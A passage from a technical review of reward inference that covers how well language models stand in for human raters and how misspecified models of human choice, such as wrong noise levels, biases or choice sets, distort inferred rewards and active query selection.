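*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two. 321 Japanese high-school students rated feedback on their biology answers from 1 to 3 on six criteria. The researchers asked six language models for the same ratings and averaged them by criterion and type of feedback. With no information about the students, the rank correlation with the students' averages was 0.64 for GPT-5 and 0.06 for the smallest model. Adding personality traits raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.71 for Gemini 3.5 Flash but cut it from 0.53 to 0.10 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. An experimenter without human ratings could not have known which of these models to trust.

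### Success rates with simulated customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured task success instead of preferences. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, asked an AI agent to handle shopping requests such as returning an order. Each person did four tasks from a pool of 18. GPT-4o played both the agent and the simulated customer. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels by how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with the simulated customer.

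Their calibration error is the gap between the success rates with human and simulated customers, averaged over the levels:

$$\text{error} = \sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|$$

where wᵢ is the share of human attempts at level i. For participants in the United States it was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 31% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39%.

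Some of this gap would probably appear even with a perfect simulation, because each task had only five runs. A task with a true success rate of 15% fails all five runs 44% of the time and would count as impossible. Two other results do not depend on the sorting. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on the full set of tasks from 67% to 76%. The calibration error was also much larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7), although the tasks and simulated runs were the same for both groups.

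### Too little variety

That difference between dialects is one failure to capture how people vary, and Kirk and colleagues found another. Their simulated users' messages were far more alike than the participants' messages, most of all in conversations about emotional wellbeing. The simulated users often raised general policy topics such as universal basic income and remote work, while only the human participants brought up abortion or UK immigration. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites another study in which groups of simulated customers differed less from each other than the real groups did.

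A prior built from such respondents would give unusual preferences too little probability. Suppose one traveller in ten prefers red-eye flights, but only one simulated traveller in a thousand does. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 1 between flights, the learner then needs about five extra answers in favour of red-eyes to make up for the prior.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language models to predict what share of people would prefer each option, without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula. These shares can show how people split on one pair, but not whether the same people are in the minority on the next. Pairwise data may not contain that information, since *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that choices between two options cannot identify the mix of preferences among annotators, and that rankings of at least three options are necessary.

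### One person, one query

The simulated users in *PRISM-X* did much worse on individual rankings than on averages. The table compares each simulated ranking with the ranking by the person it was meant to imitate, over 1,855 trials. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it is 0 for random rankings and 1 for identical ones. The last row instead uses a ranking derived from each person's own 0–100 ratings in the same trial.

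| Source of the ranking | Kendall's τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 25% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| Simulated user, the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |

A τ of 0.22 means about 61% of pairs are in the right order. People reach only about 79%, so no stand-in could be expected to score close to 100%.

Models also predicted the students' individual ratings less well than the group averages. Without examples of a student's other ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for that student was around 0.1 for many models. With six examples, it rose for every model, to 0.48 at best. Examples helped most with individual answers, which reward inference needs, but often failed to improve the larger models' predictions of group averages. However, collecting six ratings from each student is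 already a small user study.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, found that four language models predicted users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common answer. They interviewed 21 computer-science researchers who were using a tool that writes personalised literature reports, and collected 1,044 judgements of its output. Users were satisfied with 73% of it. The models were given the same material the users had seen, plus six examples, and changing the prompts did not help. The test was deliberately hard, since it matched each disliked item with two that the same user had liked, one of them chosen for its similar style. But an active learner also tends to ask about options that are hard to tell apart.

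A trained model that stands in for human respondents has to reproduce their mistakes as well as their preferences. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones, and blamed the customer for 62% of the human failures but only 40% of the simulated ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* cites earlier work in which simulated participants answered questions more accurately than people. If simulated travellers also make too few mistakes, an experimenter who fits β to their answers will overestimate it, which is usually more harmful than underestimating it.

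### What training on human answers adds

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can do better than GPT-4o with a personal description. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a language model to reason about a user's state of mind before it writes the user's response. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) replaces hand-written descriptions with learned ones. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes earlier evidence that a smaller model trained to simulate users can do so better than a leading general model. It also mentions a model trained on hundreds of psychology experiments to predict people's responses trial by trial.

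Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, tested both kinds of stand-in on the same human preferences from PRISM, mostly with small models of 4 billion parameters:

| Stand-in | Accuracy on PRISM preferences |
|---|---|
| Language model with no added method | 62.4% |
| Language models with personal descriptions or histories | 62.5–63.6% |
| *HumanLM* versions, trained on other kinds of human response | 59.6–62.6% |
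| Off-the-shelf reward model | 64.7% |
| Reward models trained on PRISM | 66.2–69.5% |

Reward models did best, especially after training on the kind of answer they had to predict. *HumanLM*'s training on other kinds of response gave almost no advantage here, so skill at simulating people in one task may not carry over to another. *LLMAdBench* (2026) also supports training on human answers. In its test of advertising in chatbot replies, one small judge trained on human preferences was more accurate than a majority vote of eight untrained judges.

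The strongest result for simulation in the same paper by Zhao and colleagues comes from synthetic training data. They trained a language model to forecast prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, by reasoning about how different groups would react to the news. The model then invented questions and answered them as each of 600 survey participants. A second model trained on those answers predicted the real answers of 100 other people with 60.0% accuracy, up from 44.5% before that training. Data from the same generator without the market training raised accuracy only to 46.8%. This is evidence that training on simulated answers can help a model predict the answers of people outside its training data. However, the generator used the real participants' answer distribution, which an experimenter with no human data would lack.

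### Putting a stand-in into an active learner

A strong order effect is one of the easier faults for an active learner to correct. In *PRISM-X*, people ranked the chatbot in the first position best 24% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first chatbot best 45% of the time and the last only 7%. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomising the order, which removes the bias from averages but leaves it in individual answers as noise.

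Suppose a language model should pick flight A over flight B with probability 0.73, but listing an option first multiplies its odds by six. The model then picks A 94% of the time when A is first and 31% when A is second. Randomising the order gives an average of 63%, from which a learner would estimate β as about 0.5 instead of 1. If the model's choice probabilities are available, the experimenter can query it in both orders and average the log-odds of choosing A, which restores 0.73.

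Other errors are harder to remove because the learner chooses the queries. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge calibrated on a reference set of comparisons can be miscalibrated on those the learner selects. Treating the judge's answers as human ones can then move the inferred reward away from what people want. A general accuracy figure such as 67% is therefore a poor guide to how well a stand-in will work in an active learner. If a few human answers are available to check or correct the stand-in, some should be answers to queries the learner selected.

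## Finding how far a wrong response model moves the inferred reward

Suppose a distracted traveller answers at random 10% of the time and otherwise follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. A layover lowers her reward by 5 points and an overnight flight lowers it by 1. The learner's response model also uses β = 1 but omits the random answers.

When two flights differ only in that one has a layover, she picks the nonstop one with probability 0.9 × 0.993 + 0.05 = 0.944. The learner takes the log-odds of her answers, ln(0.944/0.056), and infers a reward gap of 2.8, when the true gap is 5. The same calculation for overnight flights gives 0.89, close to the true gap of 1. The learner would infer only 2.94 even if the layover gap were 10. The ratio between the two gaps shrinks from 5 to 3.2, and changing β would not restore it, because β rescales both gaps equally.

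The ratio matters when the learner has to weigh layovers against overnight flights. Suppose it must choose between two schedules for her month's travel, identical except that one includes a layover and the other includes four overnight flights. The layover lowers her reward by 5 and the four overnight flights lower it by 4, so she would prefer the overnight flights. The learner estimates these reductions as 2.8 and 3.5, so it books the schedule with the layover, for a regret of 1. Asking more questions about single flights would only make it more confident in the wrong ratio.

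### A bound on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general limit on this kind of damage. They measure the error in the response model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the assumed probabilities from the true ones:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_q P_{\text{true}}(q)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{true}}(q)}{P_{\text{assumed}}(q)}$$

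It is 0 when the two agree. For the distracted traveller it is 0.0013 on the overnight question and 0.071 on the layover question.

Their theorems are about demonstrations, where a person acts in a series of situations and the learner picks the reward parameters that make those actions most likely. The positive result requires strong log-concavity. This means that, as a function of the reward parameters, the log-probability of every action curves downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. If θ* stands for the true parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then

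$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{KL}\big]$$

where the average on the right is over the situations s that the person actually gets into. Improving the response model lowers the limit in proportion.

With plenty of data, the learner chooses θ̃ because, under the assumed model, it predicts the person's behaviour better than θ* does. Its advantage in average log-probability cannot exceed the KL divergence, because nothing predicts the behaviour better than the true probabilities. If θ* is a distance d from θ̃, the curvature means that it predicts worse by at least cd²/2. So cd²/2 is at most the KL divergence, which is the bound.

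This argument needs the curvature only in the assumed model. Hong and colleagues require it of the person's true behaviour as well, and one step of their proof averages over actions as if the person had the inferred reward instead of the true one. The difference matters for the distracted traveller, who breaks the stricter requirement. However large the gap, she gives the wrong answer at least 5% of the time, so the log-probability of that answer levels off instead of curving downwards. The learner's own Boltzmann formula does curve downwards over any limited range of gaps, so the bound still covers her:

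| True gap | KL divergence | Curvature c | Error the bound allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.197 | 0.117 | 0.115 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.0066 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

At β = 1 the curvature for a single gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either answer, so it is tiny when the answer is almost certain. A learner that assumes Boltzmann answers infers a gap of 5 from 99.3% agreement but only 2.8 from 94.4%, so a few slips in every hundred answers change its estimate a lot. Questions with an obvious answer are therefore a poor way to measure how much better one option is, even though they reliably show which is better.

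### An error built to mislead

The paper's other theorem is a negative result for cases where the person chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some true behaviour within that limit gives the learner a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

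Starting from the data, Hong and colleagues pick a true reward far from the one the learner will infer. They then change the person's behaviour under that reward only, so that actions in a very narrow window around each demonstrated action become extremely likely. The windows are so narrow that the KL divergence hardly changes. In their illustration, the learner sees one action at the top of the range and infers a parameter near 1. The true parameter is near 0, but the person overvalues that small part of the range.

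They consider such a person unlikely, since the bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the data. When a query has only two answers, the bias also can't be confined to narrow windows. If the KL divergence is below 0.001, the true probability of each answer is within about 0.022 of the assumed one. An error of that size can still move the inferred reward a long way, but only if the curvature is small.

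### What the condition requires of comparisons

For comparisons, an experimenter can work out the curvature directly. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features with weights θ, and let x be the difference in features between the two options. The curvature of the log-likelihood for one answer is then a matrix, the Hessian:

$$-\nabla^2_\theta \log P(q \mid \theta) = \beta^2\, p(1-p)\, x x^{\top}$$

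This matrix has rank one. The log-likelihood curves in the direction of x and is flat in every direction at right angles to it. With two or more features, then, no single query satisfies the condition as Hong and colleagues state it, which is separately for every situation. But the argument above uses only the average over all the data, so it is enough that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta^2\, p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^{\top} \;\succeq\; c\,I$$

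for all weights between the true and the inferred ones. In words, the smallest eigenvalue of the average matrix must be at least c. The feature differences must therefore span the whole feature space. If every pair of flights differs in layovers and price but never in overnight hours, c is zero and the bound allows any error at all in the weight on overnight hours.

Queries whose feature differences barely span the space are almost as bad as queries that don't span it. Suppose each hour of layover or overnight flying lowers a flight's reward by 1 point, and β = 1. If half the queries vary one feature by an hour and half vary the other, c is about 0.1 near the true weights. Now suppose the two features change by nearly the same amount in every query. In half the queries, one flight has an extra hour of both, and in the rest it has an extra hour of layover and 0.9 hours more of overnight flying.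 Then c is about 0.00014, and the bound allows a squared error some 700 times larger for the same KL divergence, because the answers give a lot of information about the sum of the two weights but very little about how it divides between them.

All this assumes that the reward is linear in its weights. A neural reward model is not linear. Neither is the regret model of Knox and colleagues, because the best achievable reward V* involves a maximum over policies. Without linearity, the log-likelihood can have several peaks. In a 3-by-3 grid example from Hong and colleagues, going up is the best move when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

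### Simulated biases and ten people

Hong and colleagues first used three 8-by-4 grids to test whether natural biases behave like the bound or the adversarial construction. A simulated person can head for a distant goal past lava or settle for a closer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves go in the wrong direction. The learner knows everything except the value of the goal, which is 3. One kind of simulated person underestimates how often moves go wrong, and another is short-sighted. In all three grids, a small KL divergence meant a small error in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

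They also derive limits on the KL divergence from the size of each bias. For short-sightedness the limit is

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With the grid's five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. Simply guessing among five actions gives a KL divergence of at most 1.6. So the formula shows that the harm shrinks along with the bias, but it is no use for predicting how large the harm will be.

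The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft or had not finished training. The pattern was the same as on the grids.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a pad off to one side. Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all ten, and gave the learner a response model that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The error in the pad's inferred position fell as the human policy's share of the mixture rose.

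This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The response model improved by moving in a straight line towards the policy that generated the data, so the last step was a matched test. A researcher refining a model of people cannot move it directly towards their true policy, and may fix one bias while leaving another that had partly cancelled it. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, so correlated features could not cause problems.

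### Which errors each model tolerates exactly

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrated behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) examine which errors in the learner's model would leave its conclusions intact if it had unlimited data. The conclusions count as intact if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, under a stricter definition, ranks all policies in the same order.

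The analysis covers the three standard models of behaviour. In the optimal model, people make no mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of each action is given by a softmax over the actions' long-term values. In the causal-entropy model, people maximise their reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping their actions unpredictable.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
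|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None (the ranking is lost even without an error) |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the best actions are still the most likely ones and no action is impossible | Only a wrong β |
| Causal-entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong α |

The Boltzmann model is so tolerant in the middle column because it can fit any pattern of action frequencies with some reward, and that reward always ranks the most frequent action highest. The distracted traveller's random answers never make her choose the worse flight more often than the better one, so the learner correctly prefers nonstop flights to layovers and daytime flights to overnight ones. But it does not recover the rest of the ranking, including how one layover compares with four overnight flights. If the learner had shown her those two schedules, she would have picked the overnight one 71% of the time.

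The guarantee about best policies therefore covers only the environment in which the person acted. Skalse and Abate add that none of the three models can guarantee the right policy once the discount factor or the effects of actions change, even if the model of the person is perfect. This seriously limits a method meant to learn a reward that works in new situations.

### Why no continuous model tolerates every small error

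A learner that gets the ranking of policies almost right still fails an exact standard. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces that standard with a distance between rewards, called STARC. It removes differences that never affect which policy is better, such as a constant bonus added to every reward, and then rescales both rewards to the same size. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way, about 0.5 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they rank policies in opposite orders.

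By this measure, if a model is continuous, as the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models are, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can move the inferred reward almost all the way to its opposite.

A traveller with β = 1 choosing between two flights, A and B, picks A 50.25% of the time if A is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if B is better by 0.01. An error of half a percentage point therefore turns one preference into the other. Excluding rewards close to zero does not help by itself, because adding 100 to the value of both flights makes the rewards large without changing the answers.

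No error in the assumed discount factor is small enough to be safe. Suppose the learner assumes 0.90 and the person's true factor is 0.91. Any reward can be changed by adding a bonus of 90 for entering some state and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. At 0.90, the penalty is worth exactly 90 when the person enters, so the change doesn't affect behaviour and the learner cannot tell the two rewards apart. At 0.91, the penalty is worth 91, so entering the state and then leaving it becomes less attractive by 1. With a bonus of 9,000 and a penalty of 10,000, it becomes less attractive by 100. Most learners also assume a constant discount rate, which is almost certainly wrong, since *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, meaning steeply at first and then more gently.

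The same holds for beliefs about what actions do. On a slippery floor, a step to the right might land straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each landing averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for landing straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On a dry floor, where the step always lands straight right, it earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

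Both problems affect demonstrations, and they affect comparisons if the response model involves V*. Neither affects a single flight booking, which has no later steps to discount and no uncertain outcomes.

### How the good news and the bad news fit together

The bound of Hong and colleagues and the theorems of Skalse and Abate can both be true because they measure error differently. Gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 are only 0.02 apart, so mistaking one for the other is a tiny error by Hong and colleagues' measure but a complete reversal under STARC. Skalse and Abate argue that distance between parameters is a poor guide to behaviour, since doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing any decision. This is right when the reward has no natural scale. But if the traveller's preferences are on the same scale as price, she loses only 0.01 when a gap of 0.01 is reversed, and she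 will not care. The loss becomes serious when a new environment multiplies the error, as the schedule with four overnight flights did.

The condition on curvature also excludes the cases behind the negative results. Adding the same bonus to every option leaves all the answers unchanged, so the log-likelihood is flat in that direction, c is zero, and the bound gives no guarantee. Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and object that Hong and colleagues never establish whether it usually holds. This is a fair complaint for demonstrations, but for comparisons with a linear reward, the experimenter can check the condition by computing the smallest eigenvalue.

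Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of their results, as long as the true reward remains among them. For comparisons, this can be done by giving every weight vector a length of 1, as Bobu and colleagues do, leaving out features that are the same for all options, and asking queries that span the rest. Different weights then always produce different answer probabilities, and because the set of possible weights is closed and bounded, weights that are far apart must produce answer probabilities that differ by at least some minimum amount. Small enough errors in the response model can then cause only small errors in the weights. However, fixing both β and the length of the weight vectors means assuming in advance how strongly the person cares overall, so the model no longer fits someone who is nearly indifferent.

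### Biased planners treated as Boltzmann

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effects of particular biases, whereas the theorems describe only possible effects. They altered the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a situation from the rewards and situations that may follow, to produce eight kinds of simulated person. Some were short-sighted or optimistic, some overestimated their control over events, and others felt losses more strongly than gains. The learner observed each one acting in small random environments with 64 candidate rewards.

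When the learner modelled biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its log loss was often worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a bigger one is beyond their planning horizon. A Boltzmann planner would do this only if the nearby reward were nearly as good, so the learner infers that it is. In the crossed test, the Boltzmann learner also did worse than its prior when the traveller was inattentive.

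Holding β fixed probably causes part of the harm, since fitting it helped Ghosal and colleagues with short-sighted respondents. Chan and colleagues did not try fitting β.

In many of the cases tested, a learner that knew the type of bias but had the wrong parameter still did much better than the Boltzmann learner. Even a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and a steep discount, did better than one that assumed no short-sightedness. This suggests that an experimenter with little data should identify the kind of mistake people make before estimating its size.

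Bias in human behaviour could even help the learner if its model of that bias was exactly right. In a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way whatever their preferred speed, so the learner's log loss was 1.38, hardly below the 1.39 of its prior. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed the preference and cut the log loss to 0.69. But the learner needs a precise model of the bias to benefit, and nobody has such a model without human data.

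### Options the person never considered

The response model can also be wrong about the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

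Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch on four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, and the learner interpreted it using a different set. Regret in the table is relative to a learner that knows the true choice set, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

| Learner's assumed choice set | Where the best option is | Mean regret |
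|---|---|---|
| Too small | In both sets | 0.04 |
| Too large | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | In both sets | −0.001 |
| Too large | Only in the learner's set | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | Only in the learner's set | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mismatches did not change what the robot did. The average of 2.059 comes from 24 trials, and its exact value means little because a single trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half the total. The extreme cases arise when the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's set, which leads the learner to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

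A traveller who dislikes layovers sees two flights, with layovers of two and three hours, and picks the two-hour one. The learner considers two equally likely candidate rewards, one that subtracts a point for each hour of layover and one that adds a point. With β = 1 and the correct choice set, the probability of the true candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If the learner instead thinks she chose among layovers of zero, one and two hours, she seems to have picked the longest, and the probability of the true candidate falls from 0.5 to 0.12.

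Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large choice set, because the person's choice is then less likely to be the worst in it. If the learner in this example adds the three-hour flight to its set, the true candidate's probability is 0.27 instead of 0.12. The error is smaller, but the learner still infers that she likes layovers. A larger set would not help in the peanut example, since the robot's set was already too large.

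Realistic habits can cause the same problem. In a fifth grid, the simulated person assumed that a path must end at the "goal", although the goal was only one of several sources of reward, so they never considered the path that avoided lava completely. The learner inferred that they had rejected this path, and it ended with a regret of 0.67.

Explicit queries are safer than demonstrations in this respect because the learner supplies the options, but the person answering may not consider all of them. A designer who reads only the first three of five reward functions in an AIRD list is choosing among three, but the learner will treat the other two as rejected.

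### People who are still learning

All the models so far assume that the person knows what they want and how to get it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead model a person who acts repeatedly, experiences the reward of each action and improves, like someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers. The observer sees only the actions. The paper is entirely theoretical, and its results depend on how the person learns.

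The person may be a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can recover only the best action from such a person, and can do nearly as well as they do by copying their most recent choice. Like a respondent who never makes mistakes, a no-regret learner may not reveal how much the actions differ in reward.

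The other possibility is someone who follows the Boltzmann formula throughout, using estimates of the reward that become accurate over time. Their mistakes do reveal the gaps. The observer counts how often they take each action, takes logarithms and divides by β. After t − 1 of the T actions in total, the error in any action's reward is, with probability 1 − ε, at most

$$\frac{2}{\beta\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big(2|A|(T-1)/\varepsilon\big)}{t-1}} \;+\; \frac{f(t-1)}{\kappa\,(t-1)}$$

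Here κ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the observed counts or under the true reward, and f is an upper bound on the person's accumulated error. Rewards are defined only up to a constant, which the observer fixes in advance. The first term comes from the randomness of the choices and the second from the person's early ignorance. Both terms shrink to zero, but slowly. With two flights, β = 1, κ = 0.27 and 95% confidence, the first term is 2.3 after 200 choices, which is more than the gap of 1 the observer is trying to measure.

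An active learner usually has far fewer answers than that, so early ignorance matters more. Suppose a traveller has never taken an overnight flight and guesses in her first 20 answers, then takes one and answers with a gap of 1 from then on. After 200 answers, 10% are guesses and the learner infers a gap of 0.89, as it did with the distracted traveller. After 40 answers, half are guesses and it infers 0.47. Discarding the first 20 answers as practice would correct the estimate, but only if the experimenter knows when she stopped guessing.

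## Choosing queries when the response model may be wrong

The error limits in the last section apply to answers the learner already has. An active learner also uses its response model to decide what to ask, so a fault in the model affects both which answers it collects and how it interprets them.

Suppose any layover lowers a traveller's reward by 1, however long it lasts. The learner correctly assumes β = 1, but wrongly assumes that each hour of layover lowers her reward by the same amount, somewhere between 0 and 0.5. On her routes, 90% of layovers last one hour and 10% last eight. In each query, she chooses between a nonstop flight and the same flight with a layover.

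Under the learner's assumptions, questions about eight-hour layovers are more informative because they multiply the hourly cost by eight. If the cost were 0.3 an hour, one of these questions would be as informative as about 20 questions about one-hour layovers. The learner therefore asks only about eight-hour layovers. She picks the nonstop flight 73% of the time, so the learner infers a cost of 1 for eight hours, or 0.125 an hour. If it had asked about layovers chosen at random from her routes, it would have inferred about 0.29 an hour.

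Now suppose a nonstop flight costs 0.2 more than one with a one-hour layover. The active learner books the layover, for a regret of 0.8, while the learner with random questions correctly pays the extra 0.2 for the nonstop. More questions would not help the active learner, because at its estimate of 0.125 an hour, eight-hour layovers still look like the best ones to ask about, and it never asks the question that would reveal its mistake. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, warn that a learner with a wrong model can keep asking similar questions and collect poor data.

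In this example the fault is in the candidate rewards, but a wrong formula for the answers can do the same harm. In the crossed test, the Boltzmann learner selected the wide pairs that its model rated as easy, but the inattentive traveller got those pairs wrong most often.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measure the damage as

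$$\text{active learning bias} = \frac{\text{expected loss after active queries}}{\text{expected loss of the best-fitting candidate}} - 1$$

Both losses are averages over the situations where the learner will have to make predictions, not over the queries it chose. The bias arises when the queries are unrepresentative and the model is also wrong. If the model is right, unrepresentative queries do little harm, because a correct formula fitted to one part of the range also holds in the rest.

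### A learner that ignores loss aversion

Sloman and colleagues tested this on choices about money. In each query, a simulated respondent accepts or declines a gamble that wins G dollars with probability p and otherwise loses L dollars. The learner assumes expected utility theory, which values the gamble at

$$V = p\,G^{\alpha} - (1-p)\,L^{\alpha}$$

where α, the only unknown, sets how quickly extra dollars lose their appeal. The respondent follows cumulative prospect theory, which describes people's choices between gambles better:

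$$V = w(p)\,G^{\alpha} - \Lambda\,w(1-p)\,L^{\alpha}, \qquad w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

Here Λ makes losses count more than gains, and w distorts the probabilities. In both cases, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 turns V into an answer, where declining has a value of 0.

The researchers generated 200 random gambles and ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 queries each. For each experiment, they drew α and γ between 0 and 1 and Λ between 1 and 2. One learner chose queries by expected information gain and another chose them at random. They scored each learner on how well it predicted the answers to all 200 gambles.

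When the respondent followed expected utility theory, as the learners assumed, both learners ended up with nearly the best possible predictions, and the active learner reached that level sooner. When the respondent followed prospect theory instead, the active learner made systematically worse predictions than the random one. The bias was generally larger when the learner's model fitted the respondent less well.

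The formulas suggest one reason. For a 50/50 gamble to win or lose $10, expected utility theory gives V = 0 whatever the value of α, so the learner expects acceptance and rejection to be equally likely and values the question at 0 bits. An active learner therefore has no reason to ask such questions, even though the answers would reveal that losses weigh more than gains. A respondent with α = γ = 0.5 and Λ = 1.5, for example, accepts this gamble only 33% of the time.

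Sloman and colleagues then had the learner assume β = 0.1 while the respondents' β stayed at 1, and the bias shrank. Assuming more noise also removed the bias in their linear regression simulations and reduced it in a classification task.

To find out why, they gave the regression learner the queries it would have chosen under the low noise level, but had it interpret the answers under the high one. The bias fell by nearly as much as before, so almost all of the benefit came from more cautious interpretation. (Ghosal and colleagues separated the same two effects of β, and found that the balance depended on which values were wrong.)

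This caution increases the number of answers the learner needs. The learner that needed about 6 answers to choose between R1 and R2 when it correctly assumed β = 1 would need about 65 if it assumed β = 0.1. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave open what happens when the learner infers β along with the preferences.

### How the errors combine

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error into parts. Let f* be the true function that the learner is trying to predict, f̄ the closest function its model can produce, and f̂ the one it has learned. The expected squared error is then

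$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big]}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]}_{\text{interaction}}$$

where the averages are again over the situations that matter in use. No choice of queries can change the misspecification term, but it does affect the other two.

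The interaction term is positive when the two kinds of error tend to have the same sign. In the layover example, the hourly cost that best fits the traveller's routes is too low for one-hour layovers and too high for eight-hour ones. The active learner's estimate is even lower, which makes the error worse for one-hour layovers and cancels it for eight-hour ones. These effects average to zero in linear regression, but they need not in a nonlinear model, such as one that predicts choice probabilities.

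Tang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the total error. The bound is proportional to the largest ratio of a situation's share of actual use to its share of the learner's queries. If one-hour layovers make up 90% of the traveller's layovers but only 1% of the queries, this ratio is 90.

Their acquisition rule, R-IDeA, multiplies the information gain of a query by two corrections:

$$\text{score}(Q) = \text{EIG}(Q)\,\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{D(h \cup Q)}{D(h)}\right)\,S\!\left(\frac{|\hat f(Q) - g(Q)| - \tau}{\kappa}\right)$$

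D measures the distance between h, the queries asked so far, and a sample of the situations that matter, so the middle factor favours queries that make the data more representative. S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The function g is a second predictor, trained to fit the same answers as f̂ while differing from it by at least τ. The last factor favours queries for which f̂ and g give different predictions.

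The experimenter needs a sample of the situations that matter, must retrain g as answers arrive, and must set λ and τ without an established method. Changing either λ or τ also changes the effect of the other.

R-IDeA had the lowest error under misspecification in all three of the paper's tests, which were polynomial regression, locating a sound source and timing blood samples in a drug trial. In the last two, it also chose the least representative queries of all the methods, so representativeness alone cannot explain its success. The result may not be robust, because when Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, tested R-IDeA on a drug-trial problem with outliers or a wrong noise model, its error was far higher than the other methods'. Tang and colleagues did not test R-IDeA on preferences.

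### Moral choices about kidneys

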